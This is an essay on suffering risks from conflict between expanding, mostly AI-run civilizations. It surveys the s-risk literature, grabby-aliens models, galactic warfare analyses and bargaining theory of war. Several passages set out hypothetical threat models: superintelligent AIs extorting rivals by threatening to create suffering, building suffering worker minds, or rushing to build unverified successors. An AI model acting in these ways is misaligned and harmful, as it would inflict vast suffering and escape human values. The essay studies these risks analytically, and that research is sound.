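# Conflict between expanding civilizations as a source of suffering on a cosmic scale

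## The argument that meetings between civilizations could cause vast suffering

A small group of writers on the long-term future fears that civilizations spreading through space could meet, fail to reach agreement, and cause more suffering than Earth has ever contained. This worry is part of a wider literature on worst-case futures, most of it from two research organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. The literature covers conflict between powerful AI systems at length but hardly mentions aliens. Only part of the argument about meetings between civilizations is therefore stated directly, and readers have to piece together the rest from arguments about AI conflict.

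### Suffering risks and the views that put them first

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor take "significant" to mean large relative to the future suffering that we should otherwise expect and could do something about. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor instead defined s-risks by severe suffering that vastly exceeds everything on Earth so far. Almost any interstellar atrocity would meet the 2017 definition. Under the 2016 definition, which Gloor kept in later work, a war between civilizations counts only if it adds noticeably to whatever suffering their expansion would bring anyway. Anyone who already expects trillions of miserable worker minds should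 therefore require a war to cause more suffering before counting it as an s-risk.

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls a moral view downside-focused if in practice it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. A view that values happiness can still qualify if it gives enough extra weight to suffering. Gloor puts the threshold, very roughly, at the point where preventing extreme suffering counts 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as much as creating the best possible happiness. Upside-focused views prioritize bringing about very good futures.

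A future in which 99% of an astronomically large population live very well and 1% suffer greatly still contains an s-risk, because s-risks are defined by the amount of suffering, regardless of how much happiness exists alongside it. Althaus and Gloor apply the term even to a future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings among 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, a ratio of one to ten billion.

Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically, need not object to the label, but they reject the priority that goes with it. They would accept the 1% if there were no way to have the 99% without it. Sotala and Gloor point out that even classical utilitarians would reject a history in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all time. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more optimistic, although they too think that most of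 the value or disvalue at stake lies in futures where humanity colonizes space. People who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture will side with Gloor, as will many who give extra weight to the worst off. The dispute matters somewhat less if one can rescue the 1% without sacrificing the rest, since nearly every value system would want that.

A related dispute is whether to go into space at all. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres favors a "maximin" rule, under which we make the worst case as good as possible, and thinks it is a decisive reason against colonization. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, grants that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion but calls Torres's Hobbesian picture of space "largely flawed". In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026),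 Caleb Peppiatt argues for delaying any effectively irreversible step, such as launching self-replicating probes, until someone demonstrates robust safeguards against suffering.

### Why AI would do the expanding

An expanding civilization is one that spreads through space, holds what it takes and visibly changes it. The economist Robin Hanson calls such civilizations "grabby". Most writers on s-risks expect machines to do the spreading. Matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a powerful AI would seek them whatever its aims, and nearly all of both lie beyond Earth. Gloor adds that the goals of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could be more stable than any constitution, so such systems might stay in charge for millions or even billions of years. Machines can also spread more easily than biological beings. Making a planet habitable takes at least thousands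 of years, and as Tomasik (2011) observed in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, digital minds don't need a habitable planet. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates of up to 10<sup>25</sup> minds around a single star and tens of millions of galaxies within eventual reach.

Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, is less sure that the expansion will happen. In *Thoughts on space colonisation*, Baumann (2020) compares the Americas with Antarctica. Both cost about the same to reach, but Europeans settled widely in the Americas, where they found land much like their own, while Antarctica has only a few research stations. Space is even less habitable than Antarctica, which has air and normal gravity. Baumann thinks future AI systems are more likely than people to want resources in space, though he notes that mining and energy make up only a small part of today's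 economy. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said he remained "fairly skeptical" of large-scale colonization, but that the stakes might still justify attention to it.

Baumann is worried about the technological capacity to create suffering on a large scale, rather than about settlement itself. Asteroid mines and small colonies are not s-risks. But a society could use distant matter and energy to run suffering minds even if all its members stayed at home, and Baumann finds this more plausible if nobody has a better use for the resources. If he is right, the number of planets each civilization has settled is a poor guide to how bad a meeting between them could get.

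### How the argument developed

Brian Tomasik's essay, hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, is the oldest of the main texts, and Althaus and Gloor credit him with more or less coining the term "suffering risk". He estimated a probability of about 70% that human or post-human colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. The essay discusses aliens at greater length than the later texts do. Tomasik guessed that humans are more compassionate than the average civilization, hoped that contact might allow persuasion and trade, and remarked that more agents competing for the same region of space "might lead to dangerous outcomes".

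He also offers a calculation. Suppose colonization under humane values causes 0.5 units of suffering and colonization by aliens causes 1. Let *P* be the probability that aliens will take our region if we do not, and *Q* the probability that Earth's own expansion slips out of humane control and turns out as badly as the aliens' would. The expected harm of going is then *Q* + 0.5(1 − *Q*), and the expected harm of staying is *P*. Going is better only if

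*P* > 0.5 + 0.5*Q*.

If *Q* is one half, *P* must exceed 75%, a figure Tomasik finds hard to defend given how little we know about why the sky looks empty. The inputs are for the sake of argument, and he shows that others could reverse the answer. The calculation assumes that either one civilization or the other colonizes the region, so it omits the case of interest here, in which both arrive and fight.

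Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, devote one sentence to strategic conflict. They say that a faction without compassion could threaten to bring about terrible states of affairs to extort a compassionate rival. They don't mention aliens. Kaj Sotala and Gloor, in a 2017 paper written at the Center when it was the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, mention meetings with other civilizations only in passing, as something an AI might run simulations to forecast.

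Gloor's 2018 essay comes closest to stating the fear outright, but only in one sentence. Gloor warns that conflict or extortion could produce "tremendous amounts of disvalue", either during a struggle among AIs on Earth for control of the future or "perhaps in the distant future should superintelligent AIs ever encounter other civilizations".

In the other passage, which explains part of a diagram, Gloor writes that an AI with humane values would never create a dystopia through extortion, but that the threat arises only when such an AI exists alongside an unaligned AI (one that does not share human values) or an "alien AI encountered during space colonization". The reasoning is that an extorter needs a victim who cares. This is a little too strong, because anything with goals has something to lose, and one could threaten an AI that wanted only paperclips by threatening to melt them. But nobody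 would threaten that AI with suffering, and suffering is what makes the threat an s-risk. In a footnote to the same essay, Gloor raises the opposite possibility, that a humane AI might trade with AIs elsewhere in the universe and bargain for less suffering.

Baumann's work offers a general theory of s-risks but says little about aliens. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018) mentions them only to note that nobody has observed any, which Baumann takes as evidence that natural suffering is not common across the universe. *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann 2019), on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, assumes that the universe is currently unpopulated. It lists four conditions that make s-risks more likely or worse: advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, inadequate security against bad actors, and sharply divergent values. Baumann guesses that a world with all four is more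 than four times as bad as a world with one, since a society that does well in one respect can partly make up for failures in another.

Two civilizations with separate evolutionary histories would seem to score badly on at least the last two items on Baumann's list, since they would have no common police and perhaps few common values, though Baumann does not claim this himself. He does consider a future in which our own descendants hold several centres of power in different galaxies, too far apart to attack one another easily. He suspects that strong defences may be worse than strong offence, because outsiders could not deter a well-defended ruler from creating suffering at home.

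Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) turned these concerns into a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its aim is to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems and the people who use them. The opening chapters discuss states, AI laboratories and the systems they deploy, and the statement of aims does not mention extraterrestrials. Much of the reasoning about threats and commitments concerns rational agents in general, so it could also apply to civilizations from different stars. Whether it does depends on what those civilizations could learn about each other, which the opening chapters do not address.

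### From conflict to suffering

The most direct way war could cause suffering, and not only destruction, is through a threat that somebody carries out. One of Gloor's historical precedents is a besieging army that promises to spare civilians from torture if their city surrenders. Baumann imagines advanced powers doing the same in an escalating war, each threatening worst-case outcomes to make the other yield. Sotala and Gloor mention civilizations that might deliberately create highly optimized suffering to extort those who want to reduce it. Extortion here means threatening harm, at some disadvantage to oneself, unless the target gives something up. The target's compassion creates the leverage, and Baumann notes in a footnote that more compassion may increase the risk of deliberate harm even as it reduces the risk of accidental harm.

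Suffering could also come from the minds that a civilization builds to compete. Evolution's reliance on pain suggests that it may be a simple way to steer behaviour. Sotala and Gloor argue that an indifferent superintelligence might therefore build workers and subagents that feel pain. They cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive ones encourage open-ended play and building up personal resources. An AI building obedient workers might have a use only for the negative emotions.

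Rival civilizations would also need to predict each other's actions. Tomasik describes AIs planning a war much as game-playing programs choose a move, by examining many possible continuations. If accurate predictions required detailed models of the combatants, the modelled combatants might suffer too. Gloor expects futures with several competing powers to contain especially many sentient subsystems, since each power would have to keep modelling the others under time pressure.

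All of this could happen without fighting or even contact, because a civilization that only suspected it had neighbours could start simulating them. An expanding AI would probably use workers whether or not it had rivals, so only the additional minds can be attributed to conflict. The argument also depends on whether digital minds can suffer. Gloor calls this question difficult and controversial, and argues that even a 5% credence that they can would matter given the numbers involved.

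Competition might also cause suffering more slowly, by favouring values that are indifferent to it. Suppose one rival values pleasure and disvalues suffering, while another values pleasure and disvalues nothing. Suppose also that expansion at full speed causes *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value. The first rival counts *x*/10 units of suffering against each unit of value, so it has reason to slow down and check its machinery. The second counts nothing against the value and leaves at once. Other things being equal, the indifferent rival ends up with more of the universe, whether the two come from one planet or from different stars.

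The best objection is that the first rival can hurry too. It could grab territory now and work out what to do about suffering later, so its scruples wouldn't slow it down. This works for some decisions, such as how to design happy minds, but not for preventing suffering that the expansion itself causes. It also fails for conflict, because a civilization has to prepare for a meeting before it happens. Still, the argument gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. If checking the machinery slows careful civilizations by a thousandth, they lose very little. If the effect is strong, it undercuts Tomasik's hope that humans would be kinder colonists than most, because the humans who spread fastest would come to resemble the aliens who spread fastest.

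Tomasik reports a version of the argument that Caspar Oesterheld suggested to him. Even an AI in sole control of Earth might fear competition from extraterrestrials, rush to build more powerful successors without verifying their goals, and so lose the values it started with.

### One path among many

In the discussion beneath Gloor's 2018 essay, a reply apparently by Gloor concedes that very good outcomes seem a lot more likely than very bad ones, because future people would try to bring about the good ones, whereas the very bad ones require things to go wrong "in very specific ways". But the essay itself argues that s-risks are disjunctive, meaning that many separate paths lead to them, and psychologists have found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If there are ten independent paths with a 1% chance each, the chance that at least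 one occurs is nearly 10%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the paths are surely not independent. Most of them involve indifferent AI and large-scale colonization, so if neither occurs, most of the paths are ruled out together.

The reply also gives weaker support for concern about conflict between civilizations than for concern about s-risks as a whole. Such a conflict is only one path to an s-risk, and it requires five steps. Other civilizations must exist within reach, they and we must both expand, we must meet, bargaining must break down, and the breakdown must cause suffering rather than only destruction. If each step has an even chance, the probability of all five is about 3%. If the first two instead have a one-in-ten chance each, it falls to roughly one in 800. A strongly downside-focused person might act on either number. According to the reply beneath Gloor's essay, the probability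 that would justify action is quite low for such people, so disagreements seldom depend on it.

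## Whether expanding civilizations would meet, and whether either could conquer the other

Two civilizations can fail to reach agreement only if both exist, expand and come within reach of each other. Nobody has observed another civilization, so estimates of how likely this is come from models based on a few facts about Earth and an apparently empty sky. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model, which is directly about extraterrestrials but does not cover suffering.

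### When neighbours would arrive

The model starts from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Reaching our level takes a series of steps, such as the first appearance of life and the origin of complex cells. A step is "hard" if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets never complete all the hard steps, and the chance that a planet does so within a time *T* grows as *T*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of hard steps.

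On the rare planets that complete all *n* hard steps in time, the steps take about equally long on average, even if some are much harder than others. The timing of events on Earth therefore gives a rough estimate of *n*. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so each step, and the time left after the last one, should take about 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, while the 1.1 billion years that remain suggest about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value in their model and treat 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

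If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it will appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humans therefore look surprisingly early. Their explanation is that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, after which no newcomer can arise in empty space as we did.

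Besides *n*, the model has two parameters. The first sets how often expanding civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a typical date for one to begin, which assumes only that humans might expand, not that we will. The second is the speed of expansion, which they infer from our seeing no altered regions in the sky. Slow civilizations would be visible long before they arrived, as patches much larger than the full Moon, and speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit what we see badly. A civilization spreading at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the first light from it, so most places from which one could see it are already inside it.

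On these estimates, expanding civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Each territory would then be very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years across, given the paper's figure for the density of galaxies. Our descendants would meet a neighbour in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In one worked case, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1%.

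Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep peaceful borders. For simplicity, the paper's illustrations show them stopping at the border. The model estimates when civilizations would meet, but it provides no evidence that they would fight.

### Objections to the model

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. They suggest that Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and people, and that each appeared once the environment allowed it. On this account, we arrived late in Earth's habitable lifetime because the conditions we need took billions of years to develop. They do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and they concede that the usual candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as it predicts.

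Dropping the hard steps does not make a meeting less likely, however. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping models expansion without them, using only the rate at which galaxies launch waves of expansion, the speed of the waves, and the earliest time at which one could start. The share of the universe already filled is 1 − *e*<sup>−*kλ*</sup>, where *λ* is the launch rate and *k* depends on the speed and the starting time. For waves that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full by now if about one galaxy in a million has ever launched one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. But without the hard steps, we lose a reason to think that the true rate is anywhere near these values. It could be so much lower that we have no neighbours to meet.

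Kipping favors the view that almost no civilizations expand. According to Hanson's reply, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Kipping also thinks that planets around small stars are probably unsuitable for creatures like us, which would remove most of the puzzle of why we appeared so early. Hanson concedes that it is somewhat surprising that we orbit such a large star. But he argues that if intelligence is common among the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars in the observable universe, the chance that any one intelligent species expands would have to be implausibly small to leave the sky empty.

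Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, add that a mostly full universe with an empty patch around us is hard to reconcile with the Cosmological Principle, the idea that no place in the universe is special. This seems the weakest of the objections, because only people in an empty patch could wonder why their surroundings are empty.

Expanding civilizations may also be there without our having noticed them, a possibility that *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises against Hanson's assumption that they are highly visible. Hanson and colleagues grant that, in this case, we can't infer anything about their speed from the fact that we see none. But speed doesn't change the time until civilizations meet in the model, because slower ones also start closer together.

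Lorec objects in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* that if the civilizations that fill the universe are populous and sentient, most observers live in them, and the deadline does not explain why we are among the few who came before. This objection is relevant to s-risks because expanding civilizations must contain sentient minds for their conflicts to cause much suffering. It also raises the question of which observers we should compare ourselves with, which matters more than any of the astronomy.

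### Reasoning from one's own existence

Tristan Cook's 2022 extension of the model, begun during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, began with a range of possible values for each of eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the share of civilizations that expand. Cook then updated these ranges on the evidence that we exist on a planet like ours and see no expanding civilizations, using two rival rules for treating one's own existence as evidence.

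Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours universes containing many observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from only the actual observers in some chosen class. This favours universes in which observers like us make up a large share of that class, even if we are few in total.

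Under self-indication, Cook is almost certain that many expanding civilizations lie in the region our descendants could affect or meet. If Earth never produces one, others will take most of the space. Under self-sampling, he is about 85% confident that there are none, which contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who in effect use the same rule. His confidence falls to around 60% when he gives more weight to planets that stay habitable for very long periods. Kipping's simpler model is also sensitive to the choice between the two rules, with self-indication favouring a universe about 63% full and self-sampling giving hardly any guidance.

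Cook attributes the disagreement to an inconsistency in Hanson's argument. Hanson and colleagues implicitly compare us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, but with all advanced life when they argue that we are early. Cook holds that using either comparison throughout weakens the case for a deadline. Hanson replies in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook's starting assumptions already favoured few hard steps and short-lived planets. Cook's main range for the longest habitable lifetime has a median of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years. Hanson says that an analysis giving so little weight to long-lived planets and many hard steps cannot show that the two are incompatible. This is a fair objection, but it leaves a deadline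 as only one possible explanation of our earliness. Philosophers don't agree on how to choose between the two rules, so the chance that we have neighbours could reasonably be put anywhere from about 15% to nearly 100%.

Cook also adds conflict to the model, which hardly anyone else has done. He considers total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of welfare and who also consider that people like them elsewhere face the same choice. They should normally act as if neighbours were almost certain. But if meetings are likely enough to lead to conflicts in which everyone loses resources on average, they should act as if they had no neighbours, because they can gain more in universes where nobody will fight them. Cook assumes the conflict and the losses, so this is not evidence that conflict would happen. Someone with a downside-focused view might well conclude the opposite and pay most attention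 to universes with neighbours, since that is where conflict would occur.

He also points out that people designing AI now may be able to influence meetings hundreds of millions of years away, if the values and commitments of an AI that later runs a civilization become fixed. He refers readers to Clifton's agenda for ways to make such an AI less prone to conflict, explicitly extending Clifton's work on AI systems to encounters with aliens.

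### War between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of war between two civilizations, which Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented in a 2026 video. In Millidge's scenario, each side controls a whole galaxy, uses the energy of all its stars and has no useful technology left to invent. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, the distance between the Milky Way and Andromeda, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that war at this distance is defence-dominant, meaning that attacking takes far more resources than defending.

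Lasers are the fastest weapon. An attacker could collect the light of many stars and send 10<sup>35</sup> watts across the gap, and the defender would have no warning before the beam arrived. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, which the beam would deliver in about a millisecond. Wiblin says it would take a few microseconds, but the difference doesn't affect the argument because a planet could not move out of the way in either time.

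Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggests. Light spreads as it travels, and the mirror has to be roughly

*D* ≈ *λL*/*d*

wide, where *λ* is now the wavelength, *L* the distance and *d* the width of the spot. To put one-micron light on a spot 10,000 kilometres wide, a little smaller than Earth, the mirror must be about 2.4 billion metres across, six times the distance to the Moon. Millidge had in mind mirrors thousands of kilometres across. One of 1,000 kilometres would spread its light over some 24 million kilometres, and Earth would catch less than a millionth of it. Even so, with 10<sup>35</sup> watts behind it, such a beam would destroy Earth in about an hour. Planets are therefore doomed with or without the giant mirror, but with smaller mirrors the attacker spends millions of times as much energy on each.

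An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, rightly objects to the claims about focusing but overstates the required width. It gives 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> metres, whereas its own formula yields about 10<sup>11</sup> for a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. It also objects that emitters spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because signals between them would take too long. This is true, but an attacker planning a first strike has millions of years to synchronize its clocks.

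The best defence against lasers is to move. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict the positions of stars and planets over that time, but not those of habitats that change course at random. Millidge therefore suggests that the defender extract the hydrogen from its stars and share it among billions of mobile habitats. Illuminating the whole galaxy would not work either, because 10<sup>35</sup> watts spread over a galaxy 100,000 light years wide is about a ten-millionth of a watt per square metre, which is too weak to harm anyone.

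Projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light can find moving targets as they approach and steer towards them, but defenders get warning. At 90% of the speed of light, a projectile from Andromeda arrives over 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and even a defender who first notices it inside the galaxy has decades or centuries to respond. The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A laser that boils off some of its surface will push it sideways, and in nearly empty space a small push is enough to make it miss if it comes early enough.

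According to the anonymous critique, this takes more energy than Millidge implies, about 10<sup>20</sup> joules for a projectile of a million tonnes. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10<sup>26</sup> joules, so by the critique's figure the defender uses a millionth of the energy the attacker does. Detecting the projectiles is harder, since an attacker could make them cold and dark and send them in enormous numbers.

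Invasion fleets are the least effective form of attack. They must carry enough fuel to slow down on arrival, and their exhaust would point toward the defenders, which could reveal them. Magnetic sails could slow them without fuel, as the critique notes, but would also emit visible radiation. Once there, the invaders would face the industry of a whole galaxy while their own supplies were millions of light years away. Their best chance is to slip in a few self-replicating machines after a long bombardment, because the defender would have to find and destroy every one.

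If all this is right, conquest uses up more resources than it gains. In Wiblin's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would end up with more of them by converting its own galaxy and leaving its neighbours alone. The critique comes to the same conclusion after all its corrections. Still, nobody has totalled the resources that a whole campaign would use up on both sides, and the conclusion assumes that the opponents are evenly matched and that the defender prepared long in advance.

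A universe in which no civilization can conquer another is still not safe from s-risks. A civilization can threaten to create suffering inside its own borders, and Baumann's worry about rulers whom outsiders cannot deter applies fully to a galaxy that outsiders cannot conquer. Strong defences might also make wars longer. Millidge expects a war between galaxies to last millions of years, and an attacker willing to keep committing resources could maintain a siege indefinitely.

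### When attacking might pay

Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about wars between star systems. In the early Cold War, some Americans favoured striking the Soviet Union before it had built many bombs. Gwern argues that the reasons a first strike was tempting then apply more strongly in space, where an attack can come from any direction, devastate its target, arrive with little warning and overwhelm any defence. An attacker could push asteroids or comets at an inhabited planet, and shattering one would not stop the debris.

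Gwern thinks the threat of retaliation, which kept the peace in the Cold War, would fail to deter these attacks because the victim would not know whom to blame. A rock from the victim's own outer system would carry no evidence of who moved it. An attacker could even steal a rock from a third party and let that party take the blame.

Gwern also argues that a defending planet can bury its weapons, use its oceans to absorb heat, and build bigger lasers than any ship could carry. But a large asteroid has some of the same advantages and only needs to survive until impact. Gwern admits it is unclear who would win and mostly assumes the worst.

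Much of the disagreement between Gwern and Millidge is about distance and preparation. In Gwern's scenario, the victims live on planets, which Millidge agrees are easy targets. Millidge also finds attack and defence much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, or within a shared galaxy, than over longer distances, because attackers can aim better and defenders get less warning.

In the scenario that Hanson and colleagues describe, two civilizations that meet would have begun hundreds of millions of light years apart, so neither could easily attack the other's home. But they would meet in galaxies that one or both had only just reached and had had little time to fortify. Millidge expects short wars over galaxies that two colonizers reach at about the same time, so war is most likely where the argument that defenders have the advantage is weakest.

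Wiblin allows for exceptions too. A young civilization clustered around a few planets and stars, like ours, could fall to a first strike. He takes some comfort from nobody having attacked Earth in the past billion years, and thinks we could have backups in scattered orbits within a thousand years. If someone in Andromeda noticed our cities and fired at once, the beam would arrive about five million years after the cities were built, by which time our descendants should have dispersed. To catch a civilization while it is young, a distant attacker would have to fire at any planet with life on it. Nearby rivals could wait for better evidence, and researchers have used simulations to explore their temptation to strike first.

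The other exception is an attacker who values destruction for its own sake, perhaps for ideological reasons, and so doesn't care whether it gains anything else from the war. Wiblin replies that its campaign would be visible across the universe and might provoke others to intervene, and that if it wanted its enemy to stop doing something, it could probably achieve that with fewer resources by negotiating. Neither reply helps much against an attacker who simply hates its target. This exception is more worrying for s-risks, because a quick first strike kills its victims, whereas an attacker who hates them may want to keep them alive.

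### Whether staying home avoids the risk

One response to all this is that humans should not expand. Whether that would reduce suffering depends on who would take the space instead. Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism about human survival, has stated the condition precisely. Suppose that human expansion would be bad on balance, and count its harm as 1. If humans die out, other colonizers take our region with probability *p* and do *x* times as much harm, so the expected harm is *px*. Preventing human extinction is then still good only if *px* > 1, or

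*x* > 1/*p*.

If *p* is 0.5, the others must be more than twice as bad as we would be. When *x* is 2, this is the same as Tomasik's condition for the case where Earth's expansion is certain to stay humane.

The choice of anthropic rule also matters here. If Cook's self-indication result is right, *p* is close to 1 and the others need only be slightly worse than us. If his self-sampling result is right, *p* is at most about 0.15 and they must be nearly seven times as bad. Nobody has good grounds for saying whether the others would be worse than us, or by how much.

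DiGiovanni's condition, like Tomasik's, leaves out conflict between the colonizers, but it is easy to add. If meeting the others would cause extra harm *c*, measured in the same units, the expected harm of our expanding is 1 + *pc*, and the condition becomes *x* > 1/*p* + *c*. With *p* at 0.5 and a conflict as harmful as human expansion itself, the others must be more than three times as bad as us. The revised condition overstates the case for staying away because it assumes there would be no conflict without us. In the universe that Hanson and colleagues describe, neighbours would spread into the region we left empty and meet each other there. Humans who survived but stayed on Earth would take no part in those disputes, but they would live on the kind of fixed, predictable target that Millidge and Gwern both consider hardest to defend.

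## Why rational civilizations might still fight or carry out threats

War uses up resources that the two sides could otherwise have divided between them. Two civilizations would therefore both do better to agree in advance on whatever outcome a war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational states from reaching such an agreement, and Clifton asked the same question about AI systems. Neither was writing about aliens, but the algebra does not depend on who the parties are.

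Suppose A and B both want a region worth 100, a war would do damage worth 20 to each of them, and both believe that A would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 80. The width of this range equals the combined damage, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting.

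The destruction war causes gives both sides a reason to settle only if those who decide on war count it as a loss. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, point out that a conflict that is harmful by human standards might not be harmful by the standards of the AIs fighting it. If the victims were minds that neither side cared about, their suffering would not widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

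### Hidden strength and bluffing

Now suppose A privately expects to win with probability 0.9, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 90 − 20 = 70 from war, so it will accept no less. B expects 60 − 20 = 40 from war, so it will concede at most 60. No deal satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 50 percentage points and the combined costs of war can offset a difference of at most 40.

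Two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so Fearon argues that a gap like this must come from something only one side knows. B has reason to doubt what A says about its strength, because a weak A would make the same claim to get a better deal, and proof might give away A's plans. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, whose chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan's estimate was better partly because its spies had shown it how to attack, and explaining this would have helped the Russians prepare. Civilizations that protect themselves by moving unpredictably, as Millidge recommends, would have a similar problem, since they could hardly prove their strength without showing where they were.

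War can also break out when both sides agree on their odds of winning. In a simple version of Fearon's model, two sides dispute resources worth 100, and each would win a war half the time. War would do 20 worth of damage to A, but A doesn't know how much it would do to B. There is a 75% chance that the damage to B would be 40, in which case B will concede up to 90, and a 25% chance that it would be only 10, in which case B will concede up to 60. If A demands 60, it is certain to get 60. If A demands 90, it has a 75% chance of getting 90 and a 25% chance of a war with an expected value of 30, so it gets 75 on average. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 25% risk of war. B can't prevent this by saying that war would do it little damage, because it would say so either way.

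Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information is a poor explanation of long wars, since each side usually learns what the other can do within a few years of fighting. Learning this could take millions of years in a war between galaxies. Powell also notes that learning more doesn't always bring peace, as when Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

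### Promises without an enforcer

Even with full information, A and B might fight because A cannot make a binding promise. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will be 0.95 by the time the two sides divide the region. Once A is that strong, it can get 95 − 20 = 75 by fighting, so B can expect at most 25. If B fights now, it gets 50 − 20 = 30. B therefore attacks, although both would have preferred a split of 65 to 35. A would promise B the 35, but later it would have no reason to keep the promise, and no court could enforce it. On Fearon's account, B fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not a later attack by A.

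Powell shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when what the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the surplus from keeping the peace. In the example, A's figure rises by 45, from 30 to 75, while today's surplus is 100 − 30 − 30 = 40. Millidge's galaxies have no useful technology left to invent, so their strength should seldom change that fast. The strength of young civilizations might, as might that of two colonizers hurrying to fortify a galaxy they have both just reached.

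Territory makes bargaining harder because it is a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in 1939, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. But Fearon finds that such bargains must fail only if the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning a war. Two civilizations might avoid this problem, since they could transfer space one star at a time.

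A large advantage from striking first can also make peace impossible to sustain. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each wins 75% of the time if it attacks by surprise. After subtracting losses of 20 from fighting, each can expect 55 from attacking, so each needs at least 55 to stay peaceful. Together they need at least 110, but there is only 100 to share. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't prevent an attack that destroys the victim, since the victim can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that advantages this extreme have caused wars between states, and if Millidge is right about defence, such advantages should be rare between galaxies.

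Powell treats stakes that seem impossible to divide as one more commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Clifton, adapting an argument of Powell's, imagines a war simulator that both sides trust. If A wins 60% of the simulated wars, the two sides can hold a lottery with those odds and give the winner everything. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, whereas war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. The commitment problem is that the loser might not accept the result. If A loses the draw, it gets nothing, but a real war would still be worth 40 to it. If the simulator had to contain sentient combatants, Tomasik's worry about simulated wars would apply to it too.

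Powell describes another mechanism, in which guarding the status quo forever takes more resources than a single attempt to remove the threat. A civilization that expected to defend a border for billions of years might reason this way, though it would be less likely to if defence took few resources.

### Commitment races

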